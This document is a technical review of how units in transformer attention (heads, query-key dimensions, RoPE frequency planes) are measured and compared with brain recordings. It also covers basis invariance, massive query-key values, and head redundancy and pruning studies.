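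The study also offers some evidence that the head is a meaningful unit. For each brain area, Kumar and colleagues measured how heavily the regression relied on each head. Two patterns accounted for 92% of the variation between areas in the language network. The second pattern had a correlation of 0.65 with how far back a head attends, and the regression relied more on heads that attend further back when predicting prefrontal and left anterior temporal areas. When they shuffled the regression weights among the heads of each layer, the first two patterns explained only 17% of the variation, and the highest correlation with distance fell to 0.26. The shuffle keeps each layer's weights but breaks up the heads, so the grouping into heads must matter.

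Another test measured whether heads that carry more grammatical information also predict brain recordings better. For the relation between a verb and its subject, the correlation between these two measures across the 144 heads was 0.38 in the middle frontal gyrus and −0.03 in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. If some heads were more informative in general, that could produce some positive correlations, but it would not easily explain why they appear only in some regions. The pattern disappeared in an untrained BERT and when the coordinates were shuffled among heads.

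Kumar and colleagues reduced some heads to a single number per image, and that number still predicted brain activity better than the grammatical label did. The number is a mixture of all 64 value coordinates, fitted to detect the grammatical relation. The result therefore supports using a chosen direction within a head's output, but it provides little evidence about any one coordinate.

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
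|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Query-key dimension in BERT | Query-key dimension in Wav2Vec2.0 | Head in BERT |
| Activity | Mean product in each window | Mean product in each window | Average z in each window |
| Link to the brain | Best of 128 networks | Best of 128 networks | Regression on all heads |
| Test on a held-out part of the story | No | No | Yes |
| Speech rate in the model | No | No | Yes |
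| Main extra control | None | Brain data from another story | Untrained BERT and shuffled heads |

Even the better-controlled study found no one-to-one match between heads, grammatical relations and brain areas. Kumar and colleagues add that predicting brain activity well does not make BERT a mechanistic model of how the brain processes language.

### Later work from the same laboratory

Xintao Hu's laboratory, which produced the two studies of single dimensions, later used other units. *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* measures feed-forward outputs in BERT and three generations of Llama. It summarises the time courses of all these outputs as 64 typical patterns, then reconstructs each voxel's signal during "Shapes" as a weighted combination of the patterns. Llama's patterns fitted the recordings better than BERT's.

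This avoids choosing one best match per unit, but the fit is measured on the same recording used to determine the weights. An ordinary regression with 64 unrelated patterns and 270 time points would explain about 24% of the variance by chance. The actual method penalises large weights, which reduces this figure, but the fit still needs to be tested on new data. The study also checks that the weights are consistent across listeners, but every listener heard the same words at the same moments, so speech rate could produce consistent weights too.

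*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied methods from brain imaging to language models without using brain recordings. It used independent component analysis, which separates a mixture of signals into statistically independent sources, to find groups of feed-forward outputs that are active together. Masking certain groups, typically less than 2% of the outputs, significantly impaired the models. Unlike a correlation with brain recordings, this is evidence that the models use those outputs.

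The groups recurred across texts much more often in GPT-2 than in larger models. In GPT-2, a group found in one set of texts had up to 208 close matches among the groups from 100 further texts. In ChatGLM3-6B, no group had more than eight, and most had none. The researchers suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely and that ten groups per text were therefore too few.

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses such groups to detect copied models. It extracts 64 groups from the outputs of whole transformer blocks, which combine attention, feed-forward layers and the residual stream. It then compares every group in one model with every group in another and keeps the highest average correlation. Llama-2-7B and its chat version scored 0.949. Choosing the highest of 4,096 correlations will inflate the score here as well, but unrelated models go through the same selection and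 so provide a baseline.

None of these three studies uses query-key dimensions, though the vision-language study by Ren and colleagues does. Li and colleagues, who work in a different laboratory, describe their analogy with brain imaging as purely methodological and do not claim that attention heads resemble brain regions.

### Criticism of brain scores

Most studies that compare language models with brains use whole layers and report a brain score, a measure of how well a model's internal values predict recorded brain activity. Several recent papers question what these scores mean.

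Results can depend on how researchers split their data for fitting and testing. Neighbouring brain responses resemble each other, so if the test items are chosen at random, the regression has already been fitted to close neighbours of each one. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) compared such shuffled splits with continuous ones for GPT2-XL. Early and late layers predicted best with shuffled splits, while middle layers predicted best with continuous ones. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 and −0.76 in the dataset's two experiments, so the choice of split almost reversed the result. Features with no linguistic content also scored very well with shuffled splits.

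Hadidi and colleagues extended this criticism to many models and three datasets. They conclude that shuffled splits contributed to influential but spurious findings, and that position and word rate are competitive even with trained models. They also say that many studies avoid these mistakes. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, used continuous splits and included word rate, though not position. The studies of single dimensions have a more basic problem, because they use the same recording to choose their pairs and to report the correlations.

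In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied much stricter tests to electrical and magnetic brain recordings. A model's features had to predict held-out activity better than both a baseline and the best of several controls. One control shifted the model's features in time, wrapping the end around to the beginning, which preserved their smoothness but broke their link to the story. Another used equally smooth random features. The model's features beat the baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but they did not also beat the best control in any of those.

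This result doesn't show that language models and brains have nothing in common. Requiring a model to beat the best of many controls puts it at a disadvantage, just as choosing the best of 128 networks gives it an advantage. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive score before controls were applied, so there was little predictive signal to explain away. Jia shows that the procedure can detect real structure, such as the similarity between repeated recordings from the same brain, and limits the conclusion to the data and features tested. The analysis used Narratives only secondarily, so it doesn't directly test the BERT result, but shifting the time courses would be an easy control to add to the BERT analysis.

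By contrast, Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between language models and fMRI remain after reducing the number of dimensions and when using new similarity measures. The correlations were specific to models trained on human language, which would be surprising if any smooth signal could produce them. They also depended on positional encoding, which could mean that word order matters to the match, or that position is a confound, as Hadidi and colleagues found.

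A different kind of test looks at more than one brain region at a time. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) tested whether a vision model that matches one region also reproduces that region's pattern of similarity to the others. These patterns were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models with equivalent scores for a single region could differ sharply on this test.

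The same check would work for the BERT dimensions, because Liu and colleagues already calculated the necessary correlations. If L8H2D51 behaves like network 126, its correlations with the other 127 networks should resemble network 126's. A dimension matched by chance would be less likely to fit the whole pattern, although one that tracks speech rate might still fit it if the networks also track speech rate.

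## Which query-key coordinates the architecture fixes

In BERT, queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products, so the axes along which a head stores these vectors are arbitrary. For example, L8H2D51 is the BERT dimension whose time course best matched a brain network in "Pie man", but a different set of weights could give BERT exactly the same output on every text without containing any dimension that behaves like L8H2D51. RoPE removes most of the freedom to choose these axes but still doesn't fix individual coordinates.

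### Changing the basis of a head

Let Λ be any invertible d-by-d matrix, and change a head's weights as follows:

W_Q → Λ W_Q,  W_K → Λ^(−T) W_K

Here Λ^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of Λ. Every query q becomes Λq and every key k becomes Λ^(−T) k, and their dot product is

(Λq) · (Λ^(−T) k) = q^T Λ^T Λ^(−T) k = q^T k = q · k

Every score therefore stays the same, and so does everything the model computes from the scores. BERT's heads also add biases to their queries and keys, and these biases must be multiplied by the same two matrices. This change of basis makes each new query entry a mixture of the old ones and mixes the key entries to compensate.

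For one head of BERT-base, Λ has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and W_Q and W_K together have 98,304. About 4% of the head's query-key parameters are therefore redundant, which matches the share of 1/(2H) that Morrow derives for a layer with H heads. Even this small redundancy makes every axis arbitrary.

Conversely, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that if two attention layers without RoPE compute the same function, then apart from rare special cases they differ only in the order of their heads and in changes of basis within each head (one for its queries and keys, another for its values). Adding position vectors to the tokens at the start, as the original transformer does and as BERT does with learned vectors, doesn't affect this result, because it changes only the layer's input.

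In the two-token example, let Λ be a rotation by 45 degrees. For a rotation, Λ^(−T) equals Λ, so queries and keys turn together:

q_A = k_A = (0.71, 2.12)  and  q_B = k_B = (−2.12, −0.71)

A's score with its own key is 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, and its score with B's key is −1.5 − 1.5 = −3. Both scores are the same as before, but the measures of the two dimensions change completely.

| Measure | Dimension 1 before | Dimension 2 before | Each dimension after |
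|---|---|---|---|
| Mean product | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Maximum and minimum product | 4 and −4 | 1 and 1 | 4.5 and −1.5 |
| Norm | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Norm, keys centred | 8 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Query size | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Change in attention weights on removal | 0.99 | 0 | 0.27 |

After the rotation, the two dimensions are equal on every measure, and removing either one does only moderate damage because the other still separates the keys. Rotating the axes another 45 degrees would make dimension 2 produce the whole attention pattern, so even the effect of removing a dimension depends on the axes.

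Rescaling a query coordinate or reversing its sign, with the matching change in the keys, leaves that coordinate's query-key products unchanged. Every measure built from these products, including the mean, the norms and removal, therefore stays the same. Query size changes, because rescaling can give it any positive value. Reordering the coordinates changes only their indices. The single-dimension scores are no longer preserved when a change of basis mixes coordinates, as the rotation does.

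### Properties of the function and properties of the weights

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If two sets of weights compute the same function, a claim that is true of one but false of the other describes a particular set of weights, not the function they compute. In the example, "Dimension 1 matters more than dimension 2" is such a claim, because it is true before the rotation and false afterwards.

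A change of basis in query-key space alters the queries and keys but leaves the residual stream alone. It cannot affect attention weights or head outputs, including the lengths of those outputs, but it can change lengths and angles in query or key space. In the original example, doubling the second key entry of both tokens and halving the second query entry would change the cosine between the two keys from −0.6 to 0 while leaving every score the same.

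Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. Two versions of a model with identical behaviour could discard different tokens. They don't dispute that the method works in practice, but they point out that its explanation relies on quantities the model's function does not determine. They also offer a replacement, a distance between keys that uses the queries:

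d(k_1, k_2)² = average over queries q of (q · k_1 − q · k_2)²

This is the average squared change in score from swapping one key for the other. It depends only on scores, so no change of basis affects it. In the two-token example, the distance is 8 in all the coordinate systems above.

The problem also arises with trained models. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied each head's W_Q by a constant and divided its W_K by the same constant. This kept the predictions but changed the gradients, which engineers often use to rank heads by importance. In one test, Kim used ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. Kim used this ranking to prune 22 heads from each of two equivalent versions, and the two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, about what guessing would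 give. Kim's scores rank whole heads, so even the head is a safe unit only if such rescaling doesn't change its measured activity.

### What RoPE leaves free

With RoPE, the score of a query and a key at offset τ is q^T R(τ) k, where the matrix R(τ) turns each pair of coordinates by its own angle τθ_j. If one multiplies W_Q by Λ and W_K by Λ′, all scores stay the same only if

Λ^T R(τ) Λ′ = R(τ)  for every offset τ

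Setting τ = 0 gives Λ′ = Λ^(−T), as before. For the other offsets, mixing and rotating must then give the same result in either order. Coordinates from two pairs that turn at different speeds cannot mix, because part of the fast pair would then turn at the slow speed. Stretching only one coordinate of a pair also fails, because a quarter turn would carry the stretch over to the other coordinate.

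RoPE leaves one rotation and one rescaling free in each frequency plane, which is a pair of dimensions that it turns together. Tran and colleagues prove that, again apart from special cases, a head has no other freedom in its queries and keys. A 64-dimensional head has 32 planes, so it has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096.

Write q_j and k_j for the parts of a query and a key that lie in plane j, before RoPE acts on them. When the query comes p tokens after the key, the plane adds

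‖q_j‖ ‖k_j‖ cos(φ_j − pθ_j)

to the unscaled score, where φ_j is the anticlockwise angle from q_j to k_j. Turning both parts together leaves φ_j the same, and rescaling them in opposite directions leaves the product of their lengths the same. The plane's contribution is therefore a property of the model's function. How that contribution divides between the plane's two coordinates is not.

RoPE itself changes that division from position to position, because it rotates queries and keys further at each one. Suppose the rotation in the two-token example is one radian per position. With A at position 0 and B at position 1, the products of A's query with B's key are −3.84 in dimension 1 and −1.14 in dimension 2. Inserting one token before the text moves A and B to positions 1 and 2, and the products become −0.02 and −4.97. Both pairs add up to −4.99, so A attends exactly as before if it cannot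 attend to the inserted token. A time course of single-dimension products in a model with RoPE would therefore contain oscillations caused only by the tokens' positions in the text.

The measures for single dimensions also work for planes if one first adds the product matrices of the plane's two dimensions, computed from the rotated entries. One then centres the keys, takes the norm or removes the products as before. Working with planes also avoids the mismatch between query and key neurons in Zhao and colleagues' ablations, because zeroing both query coordinates of a plane removes the same products as zeroing both key coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 planes.

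Some models with RoPE rotate only part of each head's query-key coordinates. Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, rotates 32 of each head's 64 dimensions. One can still mix the other 32 arbitrarily, as in BERT.

The slowest planes are also weakly distinct on short texts. In a 128-dimensional head with the original RoPE frequencies, the two slowest planes turn by about 0.058 and 0.067 radians over 500 tokens. A suitable mixture of the two changes their contributions by less than 1% of the lengths involved. The architecture therefore gives little support to a claim that separates these two planes on a text of that length.

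Grouped-query attention further restricts the possible changes of basis. Heads that share keys must also share any change of basis, because changing the keys requires the matching change in each head's W_Q. In Llama-3.1-8B, plane 5 of one head therefore uses the same axes as plane 5 of the other three heads in its group, but there is no such link between groups.

### A head measure that uses no coordinates

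One can also avoid the choice of axes by working with the whole matrix that turns two residual-stream vectors into a score. For a head with RoPE, this matrix at offset Δ is

G(Δ) = W_Q^T R(Δ) W_K

No permitted change of basis affects it. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses it to define a number ρ for each head:

ρ = average over Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, … of ‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²

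The offsets double until they reach the maximum text length the model accepts. If ρ is zero, the head's scores do not depend on distance at any of these offsets, while a large ρ means that distance can change the scores a lot.

ρ roughly summarises the rotation speeds of the planes a head relies on. If a 128-dimensional head used only one plane, and its weights treated all directions in that plane alike, ρ over offsets up to 4,096 would be about 1.9 for the fastest plane and about 0.02 for the slowest.

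Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head acts as an induction head. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token after it, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. Bento measured this behaviour on random token sequences that the model saw twice, but computed ρ from the weights alone.

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
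|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

The negative correlations make sense, because an induction head has to match content at whatever distance the earlier copy is. However, many heads with a low ρ are not induction heads, so a low ρ narrows the search but is not enough to identify them. Depth could also account for part of the correlation if induction heads and heads with a low ρ both tend to occur in the same layers. Computing the correlation within each layer would test this.

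Bento describes ρ as a measure of capacity. A head with a high ρ may still ignore distance on a given text, so ρ cannot replace an activity score. ρ is also sensitive to terms that add the same amount to all of one query's scores, even though the softmax cancels these terms. According to Bento, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, should keep them small.

Bento applied YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, to Mistral-7B and measured perplexity on 512-token texts (lower perplexity means better prediction). Applying YaRN to all heads raised perplexity from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest ρ raised it to 12.92. The smaller increase could result from changing fewer heads, regardless of which ones, and Bento did not report a test with a random half.

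### Normalised queries and keys

Before applying RoPE, some recent models, including Qwen3, rescale each query and key to a standard length and then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor called a gain.

Rescaling the vectors rules out stretching single coordinates, because that would change the lengths of different queries by different factors. But rotations preserve all lengths, so without RoPE a head's queries and keys can still be rotated together in any way. Rescaling alone therefore does not fix the axes.

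The gains can fix the axes. Let g_i be the query gain times the key gain of coordinate i. Without RoPE, and apart from the division by the lengths, the score is

Σ_i g_i q[i] k[i]

If all the g_i are equal, any rotation leaves this sum unchanged. If they all differ in size, only reordering the coordinates or reversing their signs leaves it unchanged, because a matrix with distinct singular values has only one singular value decomposition, up to order and sign.

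Suppose the two-token head has g_1 = 2 and g_2 = 1, and scales its vectors so that their squared entries average 1. A's unscaled score with itself is 2 × 1.6 + 0.4 = 3.6. Rotating W_Q and W_K by 45 degrees would change it to 2 × 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.2, and no new choice of gains would restore all four scores.

With RoPE, unequal gains within a plane rule out every rotation except quarter turns, which swap the plane's two coordinates and reverse one sign. The architecture then fixes the individual coordinates, though only weakly if the gains are almost equal. But at most distances, the score still multiplies each of the plane's query coordinates by both of its key coordinates, so the plane remains the better unit for measuring contributions to attention.

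### What training adds

A published model comes with one particular set of weights, and the axes in those weights are a fact about the model people use. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that the fact concerns the trained weights together with the training procedure, so anyone generalising from it has to show that it recurs across training runs. Whether it should recur depends on whether anything in training makes particular axes more likely.

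Plain gradient descent does not favor any particular query-key axes. If the initial weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, a rotated version of W_Q and W_K is an equally likely starting point, and each training step rotates with it. Training a BERT this way is therefore equally likely to produce a given model or its rotated version. Weight decay doesn't change that. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) points out that the penalty on the sum of squared weights stays the same under rotations but not under general mixing. The penalty therefore discourages lopsided scales without choosing axes.

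The weights of real models seem fairly balanced in scale. Kim checked eight public models and found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to equalise the sizes of paired weight matrices. This makes extreme rescalings less of a worry in practice, but it does not rule out rotations.

The optimiser is a more plausible source of preferred axes. BERT was trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's own gradient size. Because Adam scales each weight separately, its steps depend on the axes. Morrow notes that plain gradients never point along directions that leave the model's function unchanged, but that optimisers with momentum can move the weights along them. Morrow confirmed this in small training runs. This shows that the optimiser can move the basis, but not that it moves the basis towards meaningful axes.

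An experiment by Tran and colleagues gives some evidence on whether different training runs arrive at the same coordinates. They trained the first attention layer of small models several times from different random weights, keeping all other layers frozen. They blended the weights of two trained versions and measured how much worse the blend performed than the originals. If both runs used the same coordinates, the blend should perform nearly as well as the originals once the heads are in matching order.

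For two runs of a six-layer BERT model that classifies film reviews, matching the order of the heads still left 91% of the damage. Rotating the coordinates within each head to match as well left 16%, and allowing more general mixing of the coordinates left 10%. So the two runs learned similar heads in different coordinates.

The experiment does not rule out single coordinates as units, though. The rotations include reorderings, so both runs might have learned the same 64 coordinates in a different order. Matching the runs using only reorderings and sign flips would test this. The procedure also aligned the value coordinates, so the improvement does not come only from queries and keys.

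Vig found a BERT head in which the separator's keys are concentrated in a few coordinates, which is one sign of preferred axes. A vector in a random direction in 64 dimensions is rarely so concentrated, since its largest entry typically accounts for only about a tenth of its squared length. Comparing the head with randomly rotated copies of itself would show how unusual its axes are.

### Large values in query and key channels

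The best-studied evidence for preferred coordinates comes from models with RoPE. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei et al., 2025) computed the size of every query dimension over a text, ‖q[i]‖, and did the same for the keys. It called values massive if they were more than five times the head's average.

In Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and other models with RoPE, the massive values fell at similar coordinate numbers in many heads. This pattern did not appear in models without RoPE, including GPT-2 and OPT, or in the value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate.

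In the models with RoPE, the massive values also formed two matching clusters, one in each half of the head's dimensions. This symmetry matches the RoPE layout that pairs dimensions across the two halves, and Jin and colleagues took it as evidence that RoPE causes the pattern. It also supports using planes rather than single dimensions as the unit of analysis, because the large values occur in both dimensions of a pair.

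Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, had already measured whole planes. They averaged the lengths of q_j and k_j over ten Shakespeare quotations in Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 planes each. In every layer, queries and keys were longest in the slowest planes. The length of a query or key alone depends on the plane's free scale, but the product of the two lengths does not. Since both lengths were large in the slow planes, their product was large there too.

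#### Ablations

To test whether the model needs these values, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest entry of each head's query and key with an average value while the model read the prompt. They left the queries and keys alone while it generated the answer. As a control, they replaced small entries in the same way. The results for Llama3-8B, in per cent correct, include these:

| Test | Intact | Largest entries replaced | Other entries replaced |
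|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 76.9 | 4.0 | 77.4 |
| Finding a code in a short filler text | 100 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 95.4 | 11.0 | 95.4 |
| Facts about cities | 99.4 | 88.2 | 99.4 |
| Facts about celebrities | 95.0 | 73.0 | 95.5 |

Setting the largest entries to zero instead reduced the mathematics score to 1.6%, so the choice of replacement value hardly matters. Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values matter much more for using information in the prompt than for recalling facts from training. They found some support for this when they told models that New York had become a British city and then asked whether it was still in the United States. Intact models were right about half the time, and models without their massive values were right more often, apparently because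 they ignored the false statement.

The control is weak, however, because replacing a small entry with the average barely moves a query, while replacing the largest one moves it far. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of which entry changed from the effect of how far the query moved. A fairer control would move the query by the same distance in another direction. The score of 11% on film reviews also suggests more general damage. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model is probably failing to give a usable answer. Its output on this test became repetitive, and its perplexity rose to about 80.

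#### What the large planes do

Jin and colleagues argue that massive values carry meaning rather than position, because slow planes hardly turn as the distance between tokens grows. Barbero and colleagues also suspect that slow planes carry semantic information, and they found that fast planes are used for position. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, two heads stood out for using fast planes. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, whatever the words are.

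The second kind of head can work if all keys are the same and the angle φ_j from query to key equals θ_j. The cosine in the formula for a plane's contribution is then largest at a distance of one token. In a fast plane, the cosine falls quickly at other distances, so the peak is sharp. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without positional encoding cannot produce this pattern, because it gives repeated tokens equal scores.

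To test the role of the slow planes, they trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch and stopped RoPE from rotating the slowest quarter of the planes. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441, and on a second dataset it was almost the same (6.4429 and 6.4422). Leaving three quarters of the planes unrotated raised Wikipedia perplexity to 4.530. So the model does not need the slow rotations on texts of this length, which fits the idea that these planes match content. The modified design also fixes fewer of the query-key axes, since one can mix the unrotated coordinates freely.

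Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found a different role for a slow plane in Phi-1. The largest values across its layers lie in the 13th of each head's 16 planes, which turns by 0.001 radians per token, or about 117 degrees over the model's full context of 2,048 tokens. In one head that attends mainly to the last few tokens, this plane contributes about −35 to the unscaled score at distance zero. The contribution barely changes over the nearest 50 tokens, so the softmax cancels nearly all of it. Further back, the contribution becomes more negative and stops the faster planes from creating new attention peaks at distant tokens.

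The same plane produces the head's attention sinks. Of more than 800 tokens, only the end-of-text marker and the first line break have keys that point towards the average query in this plane, so their dot products with it are positive, and those of all other tokens are negative. The sign depends on the angle between query and key, which can't be determined from their sizes.

Jonasson also derived which planes can play this role. If a plane's contribution is to stay below its starting value throughout the context, the plane must turn less than one full circle over that length, and the angle from query to key must start above

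π + p_max θ_j / 2

where p_max is the length of the context. In Phi-1, the 11th plane turns slightly more than a full circle and the 12th turns less, and the greatest lengths rise sharply between the two. Most heads with large values also have angles above or close to the predicted limit. The theory concerns the frequency and angle of a plane, and it gives no role to either of the plane's coordinates alone.

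These studies therefore disagree on whether slow planes match content or control distance, and *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy* notes similar conflicts in other work. Slow planes could match content in some heads and control distance in others. A large value in a slow plane is not enough to tell which role the plane has in a given head.

#### How the large values arise

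Jin and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in queries and keys before and after RoPE rotates them, so the large values must already be in the learned weights. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) proposes that if some distance between tokens becomes useful for prediction early in training, the planes whose frequencies best capture it receive the largest gradients. Their rows of W_Q and W_K then grow quickly, while the rows for other frequencies stay small. This would explain why training favours certain planes, but not why it would favour one coordinate within a plane.

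*Massive Activations in DroPE* (Africa, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with a version that other researchers had trained further after removing RoPE. The original had about 1,476 massive query values and 1,497 massive key values, or roughly one and a half of each per head. The version without RoPE had 39% fewer massive query values but only 11% fewer massive key values.

Setting all the massive dimensions to zero raised the original model's perplexity from 1.30 to 1,508, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it only to 1.31. In the model without RoPE, perplexity rose from 1.49 to 22.7, so that model still depends on these dimensions, but far less. Both models' starting perplexities were low enough that they predicted the test text almost perfectly, perhaps because it included famous passages from novels, so the size of the increase may not carry over to ordinary text.

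Africa counted single coordinates, as Jin and colleagues did, and such counts depend on the basis. If all of a head's queries point the same way in one plane, with a length six times the head's average coordinate size, and lie along the first axis, their entries are about 6 and 0 times the average, and the head has one massive value. Turning the plane by 45 degrees leaves the scores computed with RoPE unchanged, but both entries become about 4.2 times the average, and the head has no massive values.

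The concentration in one plane is harder to remove. Bento and Seabra use rotations to spread out large values so that a model tolerates coarser rounding. They did not rotate queries and keys, because RoPE permits only rotations within planes, and these rotations are too few to help much. In BERT, which does not use RoPE, a rotation could spread the same large value over all 64 coordinates of the head.

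## Redundancy among heads and among dimensions

If a rotation spread one large value over all 64 coordinates of a BERT head, each coordinate would carry the same signal, and removing any one of them would make little difference. Researchers would call such coordinates redundant, but they use that word for three separate findings:

- removable: the model works about as well without the unit
- predictable: one can calculate the unit's values from the values of other units
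- backed up: when the unit is gone, other units change what they do and make up part of the loss

A unit can have one of these properties without the others. A head that attends only to a sink may be removable even if no other head resembles it. If two heads in the same layer are identical, each one's activity can be predicted perfectly from the other's, but neither backs up the other. Heads in a layer work in parallel, so removing one leaves the other's output unchanged and halves their combined contribution. Only later parts of the model can respond to the removal.

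### Removing heads one at a time and together

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a switch ξ_h, which is normally 1 and removes the head when set to 0. They tested two trained models, an English–French translator and a BERT tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translator's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. When they removed these heads one at a time, only 8 removals significantly changed translation quality, and half of those improved it.

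BLEU, the usual score for translation, counts word sequences that match a human translation, and the intact model scored 36.05. When Michel and colleagues removed 80% of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads together, BLEU fell to around 30. Adding up the changes from removing each head alone would instead predict a gain of about 2.6 points from removing all 96.

To prune heads from the whole model, they ranked them by

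I_h = average over texts of |∂L/∂ξ_h|

where L is the model's loss. Because ξ_h multiplies the head output, a change of basis inside the head does not affect this score. They could remove about 20% of the translator's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped noticeably, after which it fell sharply. Some layers were much more sensitive than others. Keeping only the best head in the last layer that links the translator's output to the source sentence cost 13.56 points.

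Heads also become easier to remove as training proceeds. In a smaller German–English model, performance after one or two passes through the training data fell steadily as more heads were removed, so no large group of heads was dispensable. From the tenth pass onwards, the model kept 85–90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads, but they continued training so that the model could adapt. They gave each encoder head a gate between 0 and 1 and penalized the expected number of open gates. An English–Russian translation model needed only 10 of its 48 encoder heads to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

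The gates on heads with a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word, linking a verb to its object, or picking out the rarest word in a sentence, tended to close last. Several heads in the full model followed the same grammatical relation, and a version with 17 heads still had every type the researchers had identified.

These numbers measure something different from those of Michel and colleagues. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the lost functions could not move there, but the encoder's remaining weights could change, so the surviving heads could learn to take over the functions of the closed ones. The result therefore shows that a translation model can work with 10 encoder heads, but not that the other 38 did nothing in the original model.

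*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives one theoretical reason for spare heads. It models attention with H heads on data with F hidden features, and finds that pruning about H − F heads causes little loss and leaves roughly one head per feature. The experiment rescales the remaining output to its original size after each removal, because removing one of two identical heads would otherwise halve their combined contribution.

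### Predicting one head from others

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measures redundancy without removing any part of the model. The researchers ran 150 passages of web text, about 30,000 tokens, through several models and recorded every head's queries, keys and values. For the keys k_t of a target head and k_r of a reference head, they found the matrix C that brings C k_r closest to k_t over all tokens. They then calculated R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains.

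In Llama-3.1-8B, predicting one head's keys from another's gave an R² of about 0.5 for a typical pair of heads. Combining the three best reference heads raised the average to 0.71, and combining five raised it to 0.76. Queries and values also became more predictable with more reference heads. In an untrained copy of the model, one head's keys explained less than 5% of the variance in another's on average.

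A rough calculation gives a baseline for the five-head figure of 0.76. If the key matrices are random and the residual stream varies equally in all directions, one head explains a share d/m of another's variance, where d is the number of key dimensions and m is the width of the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B that is 128/4,096, or about 0.03, which fits the result for the untrained copy. Five heads would explain about 0.16, so 0.76 is far above what the architecture alone would produce.

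However, training could produce this predictability in two ways. The heads' key matrices might learn to read the same directions, or the residual stream might come to vary mainly in a few directions. If nearly all of the residual stream's variation lay in 100 directions, even keys computed with random matrices would predict one another well, because 128 coordinates are enough to recover 100 numbers. Comparing the trained model with an untrained copy can't separate these explanations, because the copy differs in both its key matrices and its residual stream. Applying random key matrices to the trained model's residual stream would separate them.

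The study does offer some evidence from the weights alone. It counts the directions shared by the key matrices of a layer's heads by adding up their ranks and subtracting the rank of all the matrices combined. In checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, this overlap grew throughout training, fastest for keys, more slowly for queries, and hardly at all for values. At the start of training, the best predictors of a head were mostly in other layers, but after 50,000 to 100,000 steps most were in the same layer.

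The researchers used the predictions to save memory by storing the keys and values of only half the heads and reconstructing the rest with linear maps.

| Model | Average score, everything stored | Average score, half reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 63.6 | 58.1 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7 | 45.8 |

The part that the linear maps fail to predict still affects the models' performance. On mathematics tests, reconstructing half of Llama's keys lowered scores by 2.0 points, reconstructing half of its values lowered them by 4.3, and doing both lowered them by 6.7. How well the maps worked also depended on the kind of text they were fitted to. Llama solved 58.4% of the problems in a coding test with everything stored. With half reconstructed, it solved 39.6% using maps fitted to code, 20.1% using maps fitted to mathematics, and 12.8% using maps fitted to psychology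 questions. A head can therefore be a near copy of others on one kind of text and much less so on another.

Two heads can function differently even if one head's keys can be predicted perfectly from the other's. In grouped-query attention, heads in the same group share keys, so the R² is 1, but they can attend to different tokens.

### Heads that make up for a loss

GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing between names such as Mary and John is a clear case of backup. Three of its heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the model's margin, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's before the final softmax. Removing all three name movers reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29.

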